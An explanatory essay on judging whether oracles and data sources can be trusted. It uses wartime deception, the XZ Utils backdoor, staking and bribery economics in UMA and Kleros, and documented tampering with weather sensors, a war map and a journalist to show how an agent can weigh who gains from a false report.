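The hardest case is a source that tells the truth for years to prepare for one lie. During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, controlled practically all of Germany's spies in Britain and used them to send false reports, an operation called the Double-Cross System. The most successful was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whose British codename was Garbo. The Germans believed he ran more than 20 informants across the country, but he and his MI5 case officer had invented them all, which made the network a Sybil attack as well.

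To keep the Germans' trust, Garbo had to send true information, so MI5 timed it to arrive too late to be useful. In November 1942, he wrote that a convoy had left Scotland painted in Mediterranean colours. The letter was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa but reached the Germans after them. They regretted the delay and praised the report. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, he was allowed to radio a warning that the invasion of France had begun, again too late to help them.

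Three days later, Garbo falsely reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks and gave him an Iron Cross. He wasn't solely responsible for the deception, because other controlled agents and fake radio traffic supported the same claim. A German analyst would have seen that agreement as independent confirmation and could have graded the report A1.

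Garbo would have scored very well on a count of true and false reports. A better record would have counted a true report only if it arrived in time to be used and contained something the British would have wanted to hide, which would have excluded much of his best work. An agent can likewise judge each true report by what it was worth when it arrived. A news site that repeats yesterday's closing prices is always accurate, but that accuracy is no evidence about what it will report tomorrow.

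This makes a false reputation harder to build, but not impossible. The British could have given away real secrets, and they would probably have given away many to protect the Normandy landings. How much an opponent would give away depends on what the lie would gain, and judging that requires looking at the opponent's motives rather than the source's record.

A similar deception took place online between 2021 and 2024. Someone using the name Jia Tan made hundreds of useful contributions to XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that most versions of Linux include. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the program's overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door that could have let its author into many servers.

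Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door the following month, before most systems had installed the new version. He hadn't been investigating Jia Tan, but had noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils.

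## Making false reports costly

A source with a good record may still lie if one lie would earn it more than its reputation is worth. Many oracles therefore require reporters to put down a deposit, called a stake, and take away some or all of it if a report proves false, which is called slashing. An agent that knows only the size of the stake can still estimate how much the reporter would lose by lying.

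A staked report is safe only while:

cost of corruption > profit from corruption

The cost of corruption is what an attacker must spend or forfeit to make the oracle report something false. The profit from corruption is what the attacker gains if others act on the false report.

Suppose a price feed takes the median of 21 nodes, and each node has deposited $100,000. An attacker who controls 11 nodes controls the median. If nodes forfeit their whole deposits for reporting falsely, a false price costs the attacker 11 × $100,000 = $1.1 million. Suppose also that the attacker could take $400,000 from each lender that uses the feed.

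| Lenders using the feed | Cost of corruption | Profit from corruption | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | loses $0.7 million |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $1.2 million | gains $0.1 million |
| 10 | $1.1 million | $4 million | gains $2.9 million |

The nodes and their deposits are the same in every row. Each of the ten lenders could check the feed, compare its own $400,000 with the $1.1 million and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

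The cost of corrupting nodes often differs from their full deposits. If the penalty is only 5% of each deposit, corrupting the 11 nodes costs $55,000, and if liars have an even chance of escaping punishment, the expected cost falls to $27,500. But a node operator who is caught also loses future fees and other customers, which may matter more than the deposit.

The same deposit can also back several promises at once. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that $1 million of stake could secure either of two markets that each need $600,000, but not both. An attacker who corrupts both can lose the $1 million only once.

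### Accepting an answer unless someone objects

UMA runs the best-known optimistic oracle, a design that accepts a report unless someone disputes it within a set time. The betting site Polymarket uses it to settle questions such as who won an election. It works as follows:

1. An application posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the bond (a deposit on one answer) and the length of the challenge period.
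2. A proposer posts an answer and the bond.
3. Anyone can dispute the answer during the challenge period by posting a bond too. If nobody does, the oracle accepts the answer, returns the bond and pays the reward.
4. A dispute goes to a vote among people who have staked UMA's own token. They submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
5. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the vote moves to another round.
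6. The winner of the dispute gets back its bond and part of the loser's. Voters who backed another answer, or didn't vote, lose some of their stake to the majority.

According to UMA, 99.8% of requests never reach a vote.

UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives a default challenge period of two hours and an example in which the proposer and disputer each post a bond of 10,000 USDC. The winner of a dispute receives 15,000 USDC, its own bond plus half of the loser's, and UMA keeps the remaining 5,000. UMA keeps this share because a dishonest proposer who expected a dispute could otherwise dispute its own answer first, from a second account, and lose nothing. Doing so still reduces the proposer's loss from 10,000 USDC to 5,000.

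A disputer in this example stands to gain 5,000 or lose 10,000, so disputing pays only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. The disputer wins if the voters agree with the dispute, and the chance of that may differ from the chance that the proposed answer is false.

The system also depends on someone checking the answers. Liu and colleagues report that the usual bond on Polymarket is $750, so a successful disputer gains at most $375. If one proposal in 500 is false and each takes $1 of a person's time to check, finding the false one costs about $500. People with no bets would lose money by checking everything, though those with bets on a question have more reason to check it. Software can check much more cheaply. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) reports that a bot built for UMA costs about half a cent per question,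 or about $2.50 for 500 checks.

Voters risk very little of their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system launched in 2023, gives the initial penalty as 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote, or $1,000 for someone with $1 million staked. A vote counts as wrong if it disagrees with the winning side, so a dishonest majority loses nothing and collects the penalties paid by the honest minority.

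UMA relies on a different deterrent against a dishonest majority. Voters have to wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and UMA expects the token's price to fall sharply in that week if the vote was corrupt. Someone who owned most of the stake would then lose money. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the loss has no fixed relation to the profit from a particular market. It also doesn't compensate the victims, and an attacker could bet on the token's fall.

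Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged. In 24 of them, the possible gain from a false answer exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. That is under 1%, but an attacker would choose from those 24.

Their proposed remedy is to require a minimum stake for each vote:

required stake = possible gain / share of the stake needed to win

If a false result could bring a gain of $650,000, voters would have to stake $1 million under UMA's 65% threshold. Their stake would stay locked after the vote, and anyone could post a bond to appeal the result to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of those who had voted falsely. In simulations, paying voters at most about $480 per market attracted enough stake for 99% of the markets that the system could secure at all. The security proof assumes that somebody always appeals a false result and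 that the reviewer is always right, so the design still needs a trusted party, though much less often.

### Staked nodes and growing juries

A two-day vote is too slow for price feeds, so Chainlink and Pyth attach stakes to the nodes or publishers that supply the prices. Under Chainlink's staking system, launched in late 2023, node operators could each lose 700 LINK tokens, then worth about $10,000, if the main ether price feed went too long without an update. The penalty did not cover false prices. Pyth's system, launched in 2024, penalises inaccurate prices, but it initially capped the loss at 5% of the stake behind a publisher. Both penalties fall far short of the full loss of deposits in the example above. These feeds rely at least as much on choosing known companies with a business to protect.

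Chainlink's 2021 plan for a stronger version shows how small deposits could deter a large bribe. Any node could raise an alarm about a false report, and a more trusted second group would then decide who was right. The first node in line to raise a valid alarm would collect the deposits of all the liars. In the example with 21 nodes, the deposits total $2.1 million and the reward is $1.1 million. An attacker would have to offer every node more than that reward to keep quiet, or over $23 million in all. The plan fails if the attacker can corrupt the second group.

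Kleros, a general-purpose blockchain court, makes corruption more expensive with each appeal. People stake its token for a chance to serve as jurors, and a larger stake gives a better chance. Jurors who disagree with the final ruling lose part of their stake to those who agree with it (Lesaege, George and Ast, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, 2021). *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar court, notes that each appeal in Kleros doubles the jury and adds one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. Bribing a bare majority in all four rounds takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors.

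Tristan Roberts tried to bribe jurors in a 2018 trial run by Kleros, which paid people in ether, Ethereum's currency, for getting pictures of "doge", a dog from an internet joke, onto a list. He submitted a picture of a cat and offered jurors 0.3 ether each to accept it. Roberts told CoinDesk (2018) that it was "practically impossible to keep bribing the jurors" because the bribes would have cost more than the prize. A larger prize would have paid for more appeals, and the honest side also has to find someone to fund each round.

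Augur, an early prediction market, lets people dispute an answer by staking more tokens on a different one. If the stakes grow large enough, Augur splits into rival versions, one for each answer, and token holders choose which to join. Kleros also keeps such a split as a last resort. The split is meant to leave liars with worthless tokens, because honest users are expected to join the version with the true answer. An agent that relied on either system would then have to decide for itself which version was correct.

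### Paid to agree

UMA and Kleros pay voters for agreeing with one another because neither has a set of correct answers to check votes against. The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever stands out. Two strangers told to meet in New York tend to choose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon. Likewise, if voters all expect one another to tell the truth, the truth stands out as the answer to coordinate on.

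This works when the truth is obvious, but not when a voter has seen something unusual. Suppose that 10% of pipes leak, and that two inspectors who check the same pipe are each right 80% of the time, independently. When one inspector thinks they see a leak, the chance that there is one is only 31%, because leaks are rare and false alarms are common. The chance that the other inspector, reporting honestly, will also report a leak is 38%. If the two are paid only when they agree, the first inspector is more likely to be paid for reporting "no leak". Soon both report "no leak" every time without looking, and both always get paid.

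Jurors in the Kleros trial faced a similar temptation. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, about 70% of all votes were for "not doge", so a juror who always voted that way would have agreed with most other votes without opening a picture.

UMA's secret ballots make it harder for voters to copy each other, but don't stop them from talking to each other. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders settling outcomes in an online chatroom.

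Some questions have no clear true answer to coordinate on. Bettors traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that only some people considered a suit, and the vote went to "no". In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A larger stake doesn't help with such questions, because people don't agree on which reports are false and should be punished.

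### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to bribe voters without paying them, which the researcher Andrew Miller found in 2015. Suppose the true answer is "no", and each voter receives $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins. The promise has to be credible, and a smart contract that holds the money, for instance, can make it so.

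| Your vote | You receive if "no" wins | You receive if "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | $10 | $0 |
| "Yes", without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| "Yes", with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting "yes" pay better whatever the other voters do. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the bribe pays them if it fails. If everyone votes "yes" for the money, "yes" wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attack is named after the size of the bribe, which is the normal payment P plus a small amount, epsilon.

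Buterin discusses three replies:

- Voters can put down large deposits and lose them if they end up in the minority. With a deposit of $1,000, the bribe has to exceed $1,010. The attack still works, but with 1,000 voters the attacker must credibly promise about $500,000 instead of about $5,500. Few attackers have that much money.
- A later round of voting can decide who deserved payment in an earlier one, as appeals do in Kleros. The attacker then has to corrupt the later rounds as well. But if voters expect even one distant round to be corrupt, they have a reason to go along with the attacker in all the rounds before it.
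- Voters can coordinate so that just under half vote "yes". The truth then wins and the attacker has to pay them. Each voter would earn more by switching to "yes", however, so the arrangement tends to collapse.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that the attack is free only if it works. Some voters will answer honestly, either on principle or because they never hear of the offer. If "no" wins anyway, the attacker has to pay everyone who took the bribe. Someone who would lose from a false answer can also offer voters a rival bribe to tell the truth.

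UMA's launch penalty is much too small to count as a large deposit. Voting against an honest majority would cost the holder of $1 million in tokens $1,000, plus at most about $540 in forgone income from other voters' penalties, so a promised bribe of about $1,550 would cover the loss. The expected fall in the token's price does little to deter a small holder, whose single vote hardly affects the result and who suffers the same fall either way. Buterin suggests that voting schemes may survive in practice because enough people are honest regardless of the payments, but an agent can't tell whether that is true from the size of the stakes.

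### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have looked for payment schemes that reward honesty better than simply paying people when their reports agree. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the system uses one person's report to forecast another's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast is.

In the pipe example, if the first inspector reports a leak, the system forecasts a 38% chance that the second will too. If the first reports no leak, the forecast is 22%. The first inspector is paid:

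payment = $100 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

The outcome is 1 if the second inspector reports a leak and 0 otherwise. If the second inspector is honest, the first expects $76.33 for reporting a leak they saw and $73.50 for hiding it. Reporting the leak now pays more, even though the second inspector will probably disagree.

The method has two weaknesses. The system needs to know how common leaks are and how often inspectors err, or its forecasts will be wrong. And if both inspectors always say "no leak", each gets $95.33, which is more than they would get by reporting honestly. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy for cases with many questions. It takes the rate at which two people agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions match. Honest inspectors agree 68% of the time about the same pipe and 62% of the time about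 different pipes, which leaves a bonus of 6 points. Inspectors who always say "no leak" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn no bonus.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need to know the error rates in advance. It asks people for their answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

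score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of people report a leak and the average prediction was that 20% would, "leak" scores ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41 and "no leak" scores ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. (The full method uses a specific kind of average and also rewards accurate predictions.) Someone who has seen a leak takes it as evidence that others have too. They therefore expect the rest to underestimate how many will report it, which makes reporting the leak their best choice.

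This proof assumes a large group that starts from the same beliefs, and honesty is again only one of several stable patterns. Both methods also assume that people care only about the payment. A voter with $50,000 staked on "yes" won't change sides for $2.83, the difference between $76.33 and $73.50. The methods therefore suit routine labelling or inspection work better than a betting market.

### The Ukraine minerals market

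In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" as the answer before there was a deal. Someone else disputed it, but token holders voted to uphold it, and Polymarket paid out on "yes" on 25 March.

Accounts of the cause differ. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one holder cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, from three wallets. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names a holder with about 1.3 million tokens and says nobody seems to have made much money. Polymarket called it an unprecedented attack on the voting system, while UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. Polymarket conceded that the result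 was not what users expected but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

*Accord* states as fact that the large holder changed the outcome. That may be right, but a holder with 25% could not have done it alone, because an answer needs 65% of the staked tokens. At least another 40% must have come from other voters, who may have colluded, misread the rules, or followed what they thought would be the winning side. The lack of profit fits the last two explanations better than a paid attack. If voters were following one another, more stake would not have prevented the outcome.

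The large holder risked little in any case. At the launch rate, a holder who cast a losing vote with 5 million tokens would have lost 5,000 of them.

Since then UMA has added a managed version of its oracle, in which designated managers can set the bond and challenge period for particular requests, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2025). In August 2025 UMA also restricted proposals on Polymarket questions to approved proposers. This should reduce careless errors, since 54% of the 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the question could be settled. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* shows that Polymarket's newer contracts connect to the managed oracle and keep the system of bonds and disputes.

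None of this changes who decides a serious dispute. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a market on whether bitcoin's anonymous creator had moved any coins went to final review on 6 December, after challenges to two "yes" proposals.

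### BonqDAO and the price that nobody had time to dispute

BonqDAO, a lending platform, lost its money in February 2023 because it used prices from an optimistic oracle immediately, without waiting to see whether anyone disputed them. It took the price of the WALBT token from Tellor, an oracle that let anyone report a price after staking 10 TRB tokens, then worth about $175 in total. Others could dispute the report afterwards, and the reporter could lose the stake.

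The attacker staked the 10 TRB and reported an extremely high price for WALBT. BonqDAO used the newest report immediately and let the attacker borrow 100 million of its euro-linked tokens against a tenth of one WALBT. The attacker then reported a price near zero, which made other borrowers' loans look unsafe, and seized their collateral cheaply.

News reports put the loss at about $120 million, but the attacker reportedly made less than $2 million because there were too few buyers for the stolen tokens. Even that was thousands of times the stake. Tellor advised its users to build in a delay before using a price, but BonqDAO didn't wait. The stake served no purpose without a delay, because honest reporters had no time to dispute the price.

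### Language models as judges

If voters are slow and open to bribes, a language model might settle questions instead. Most tests of this idea come from people who build or study oracles, and all the tests score the models against a platform's own rulings.

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports the Chainlink test mentioned in the opening section. GPT-4o answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly but only 84.3% of political ones. It had trouble with questions about time, such as how many posts someone made in a given month or which of two announcements came first. Rewriting the questions with explicit dates helped.

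Kota's Yale thesis gave three inexpensive models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market whose staff settle the outcomes. The best single model answered 82.42% correctly. A vote weighted by the models' confidence reached 83.43%, but letting the models debate lowered the score to about 76%, because confident models' arguments led others to change correct answers. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the earlier formula the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

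The models were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. About 12 of the 559 automatic answers would still have been wrong, which is tolerable for small bets but not for a market worth $345 million.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on a harder set of 259 disputed Polymarket questions. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched the final outcome 89.58% of the time, and GPT-4o's matched 78.38% of the time. None of the models could reliably predict from a question's wording whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

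A model that correctly answered "no" on the Ukraine minerals deal would lose a point, because the study measures agreement with the outcome rather than accuracy. The models could also search the web. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the decision but don't describe a filter that enforced this, so some may have read the result. In a typical sequence in the study, a dispute is followed by a second proposal that nobody challenges, so the token vote may not have decided every outcome.

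Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have no deposit to lose. Corrupting a model costs as much as getting a convincing false article into its search results, and one such article misled most of the models in the earlier tests. For now, a model seems more useful as a cheap watcher that disputes bad proposals, because a mistake then loses a bond and leads to a closer look instead of causing a wrong payment.

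### Reading a stake before relying on it

Suppose an agent that insures cargo is about to pay $20,000 because UMA's oracle reports that a port closed. The agent should first check whether the answer is final, because during the challenge period it is only one person's claim backed by a bond. If nobody disputed the answer, the agent should consider whether anyone had a reason to check it. Someone probably did check if hundreds of people bet on the question, but possibly nobody did if only the agent and its customer care about it. In that case, the agent should ask for a longer challenge period and a larger bond, as UMA recommends for insurance. It could also check the answer itself and dispute it if it is wrong.

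The agent then needs to estimate the cost of corruption, counting only what liars would lose under the current rules, multiplied by the number of nodes or the share of votes needed to corrupt a report. It should leave out any stake that already backs something else and check how much the largest holders control. The stake's value can change quickly if it is in the oracle's own token. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a 2026 proposal, objects to leaving more than $7 million in bets dependent on a token worth $50 million in total, and suggests staking ether instead.

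The profit from corruption is harder to find. The agent's own $20,000 hardly matters, since nobody would corrupt a large oracle for that amount. But if bettors have $5 million on the same port closure, an attacker may corrupt the answer to win those bets, and the agent will pay out on the false report even though it wasn't the target. Deposits on a blockchain are public, as are many of the contracts that read the same answer, but bets placed elsewhere are not.

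## Asking who gains from a false report

An attacker who wants an oracle to deliver a false value can change what the oracle reads, which may be much cheaper than corrupting the oracle itself. A node that faithfully passes on the temperature from a tampered thermometer has broken no rule, so it keeps its whole stake.

The people who produce such data usually collect it for another purpose, such as landing aircraft or informing readers. They earned their record for accuracy when hardly anyone could profit from a wrong figure. If someone later offers bets or insurance on that figure, perhaps without telling them, their record may no longer be a good guide to how accurate the data will be.

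### A warm evening in Paris

In April 2026, people could bet on Polymarket on the day's highest temperature in Paris. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the site settled these bets using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, operated by the national forecaster, Météo-France. On 15 April, the recorded temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes (*France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The same sensor's reading had jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April.

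Gamblers had bet about $1.4 million on those two days, and each day's total was more than double the usual. One trader bet $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, so the market price implied a chance of about half a percent. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

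Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes. They first suspected sensor drift, then a maintenance error, and investigated further only after the second spike (Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*, citing Le Monde). The meteorologist Ruben Hallali also alerted Météo-France. His firm certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay out automatically, so he was already watching the station closely. The clearest sign was that no other station in the area recorded the jump.

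DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that Météo-France complained to the airport police about tampering, citing "physical findings" on one of its instruments. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that someone "may have" hacked the sensors (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). Many headlines mention a hair dryer, but that detail is a guess from online forums.

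Polymarket let the payouts stand and switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, so it still relied on a single sensor. The median of five stations would have barely changed during the spike, and an attacker would have had to tamper with three of them to control it.

An agent can compare stations itself. It subtracts the median of the nearby stations' readings from the reading it is checking, then sees whether the gap is normal for that station. If the airport is usually within 1°C of its neighbours, a gap of 5°C stands out. But the bets were on whole degrees, so an attacker who needed only another half degree could have stayed within the normal range.

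### An edited map

Polymarket settled bets on battles in Ukraine using a map of the front lines published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. On 15 November 2025 the map showed a Russian advance to a key intersection in the town of Myrnohrad, although nothing else suggested that Russia had got that far. Gamblers had put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would take the town, and a few stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Polymarket paid them, and by the next morning the advance had disappeared from the map. Users complained on X, and 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* pointed out how closely the edit coincided with the bet.

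The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit, but does not name anyone or mention betting. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website the day after the statement. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, but the institute has not confirmed this. The false edit is therefore certain, while the motive is an inference from the timing. The timing is also unclear, because 404 Media puts the edit early on 15 November, Washington time, and the institute puts it during the following night.

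The institute has since added a note that appears while staff are editing the map, and another that appears when the day's changes are final. An agent that uses the map should wait for the second note. Waiting gives the editor's colleagues time to spot a false edit, though it wouldn't stop an insider who could also mark the map as final.

### A threatened reporter

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket had a bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Those who had bet "no" could win if Fabian changed his report to say that only fragments from an interception had landed.

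In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how gamblers tried to make him change his report about a missile. Strangers politely asked for a correction. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. A gambler offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim, who wrote of losing $900,000, threatened Fabian and gave details about his family. Fabian had realised what was happening when he looked at the profiles of people asking about the missile and saw that they were Polymarket bettors. He kept the report as it was and went to the police.

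The threats are well documented, since Washington Post reporters saw some of the messages (*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026), but the sender's identity is not public. Polymarket announced it had banned the accounts involved.

According to The Washington Post's analysis, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and gamblers bet another $7 million while token holders argued over the result. (Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million.) Most of the money in the Post's figures was therefore bet after Fabian had published. An agent that used that day's stakes to judge the risk of pressure on him would have badly underestimated it.

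Fabian was confident that a warhead had landed, because of the size of the explosion and the army's verbal confirmation. But he said he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor blast. His report was careful enough for readers who wanted to know whether anyone was hurt, but the bet depended on a detail he'd had little reason to investigate. He considered changing that detail because it mattered so little, but he expected that the gamblers would then return with more demands.

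### Blocked rain gauges

In the best-proven case, two Colorado farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, pleaded guilty to a scheme to defraud federal crop insurance that paid out when rainfall was below normal. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and others covered official rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*). They had to repay $3.1 million and agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The drought insurance contract in the opening section would have paid them automatically on the false readings.

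The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that weather experts became suspicious when storms passed over the area and the gauges recorded no rain. A blocked gauge is harder to detect than a heated thermometer, because zero is a normal reading in a dry region. Rain also varies more over short distances than temperature does, so neighbouring gauges can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Comparing the gauges with weather radar would help, since the farmers could not block the radar.

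In all four cases the source was respected and nobody tampered with the delivery. An agent would have received the institute's map from the institute's website and Météo-France's figure from Météo-France. The attackers targeted the thermometer, the gauges, the map file and the reporter, before a signature could protect the data. Such attempts date back at least to the 1920s, when gamblers who bet on temperatures offered US weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

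### How much a bet can distort its source

Such cases don't show how often betting corrupts a source, because the sources nobody attacked don't make the news. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, measured the effect on one source, the price of bitcoin. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin rises over a five-minute window and nothing otherwise. Someone who bets on the contract can try to win by buying or selling bitcoin in the last few seconds, so the researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch.

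After the launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was still close, and a small push could decide it, as in the other windows. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the close windows, whereas a price change caused by real news would have lasted.

Dai and colleagues classified about 1,600 windows, the tenth with the most unusual late trading, as manipulated. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when late trading in one of these windows ran against it.

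The researchers also found 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest. Because they picked these wallets by their profits, some of the owners may have just been lucky, and lucky gamblers would also break even in the other windows. The bitcoin trades are stronger evidence. Hedging, the most obvious innocent reason for trading bitcoin alongside a bet, doesn't explain them well, because a bet that is almost decided leaves hardly anything to hedge.

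In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from the 14th the average covered 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the pattern largely disappeared. A similar fifteen-minute contract had shown only a 7% rise in late orders, even without averaging. An agent that uses the bitcoin price for something else can also protect itself by not taking the price from the seconds when a large bet settles.

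### Checklists for deception

Intelligence analysts routinely have to ask who might want to deceive them. The handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, by CIA veteran Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, gives four checklists for this. Suppose an agent has to pay out on the highest temperature in Paris and receives a reading of 21.9°C on 15 April.

| Checklist | What the agent asks | What it could find |
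|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Who would gain, could they reach the data, and what would it cost them? | A long shot paid about 180 times the stake. Hallali believes a few minutes with a portable heater would be enough. |
| Past practice | Has anyone done this before, here or elsewhere? | The same sensor jumped on 6 April, also on a day of heavy betting. Others have tampered with rain gauges for money. |
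| How far the source can be manipulated | Does the source observe the fact directly, and who could influence it? | One automatic sensor decided the bet. Its good record came mostly from days without much money at stake. |
| Quality of the evidence | Do other sources agree, and is anything missing that should be there? | No nearby station recorded the rise. |

Only the last row depends on the suspicious reading. The first three would have looked much the same at lunchtime, when the sensor was working properly. An agent can therefore use the first three to decide how much checking a source needs, both when it adopts the source and whenever the money at stake rises sharply. It uses the fourth to check each report.

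To find a motive, the agent should search for bets, insurance policies and loans that depend on the same figure. Polymarket names the source for each bet in its rules, so a search for the airport station would have found the temperature market, but private contracts are much harder to find.

A motive to deceive is only weak evidence that a report is false, because somebody gains from almost every price and headline. An agent that rejected all such reports would have almost nothing left to use. The checklists also don't give a score, so two analysts could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

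### Curveball

In the best-known failure of this kind, the people using the reports didn't know that the questions about the source had no good answers. The source, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans shared his statements with the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the laboratories, which did not exist, to the United Nations as part of the case for war.

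A presidential commission headed by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies' belief in the mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on Curveball. The Germans wouldn't let American officers question him. The Defense Department's service saw itself as a channel for his reports and did not try to establish whether he ever had access to the programme he described. After the war, investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he was supposedly starting work on the laboratories.

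Only one American official is known to have met Curveball before the war. The Germans had given his lack of English as one reason for refusing a meeting, but when the official met him, he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In late 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. People inside the CIA argued about him for months, but Powell did not hear of their doubts before his speech.

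Another Iraqi source appeared to confirm the story. The Defense Department's service had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his earlier report, and Powell used it too. An agent can avoid this mistake quite easily by recording which reports each conclusion depends on. When it stops trusting a source, it can then find and recheck the affected conclusions.

Curveball also had a reason to tell his hosts what they wanted to hear, because valuable information could help him get asylum. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. Analysts could have suspected both motives in 2002, but most genuine defectors also want asylum and hate the government they fled. His motives were a reason to check whether he had the access he claimed, which the agencies failed to do, rather than to dismiss him.

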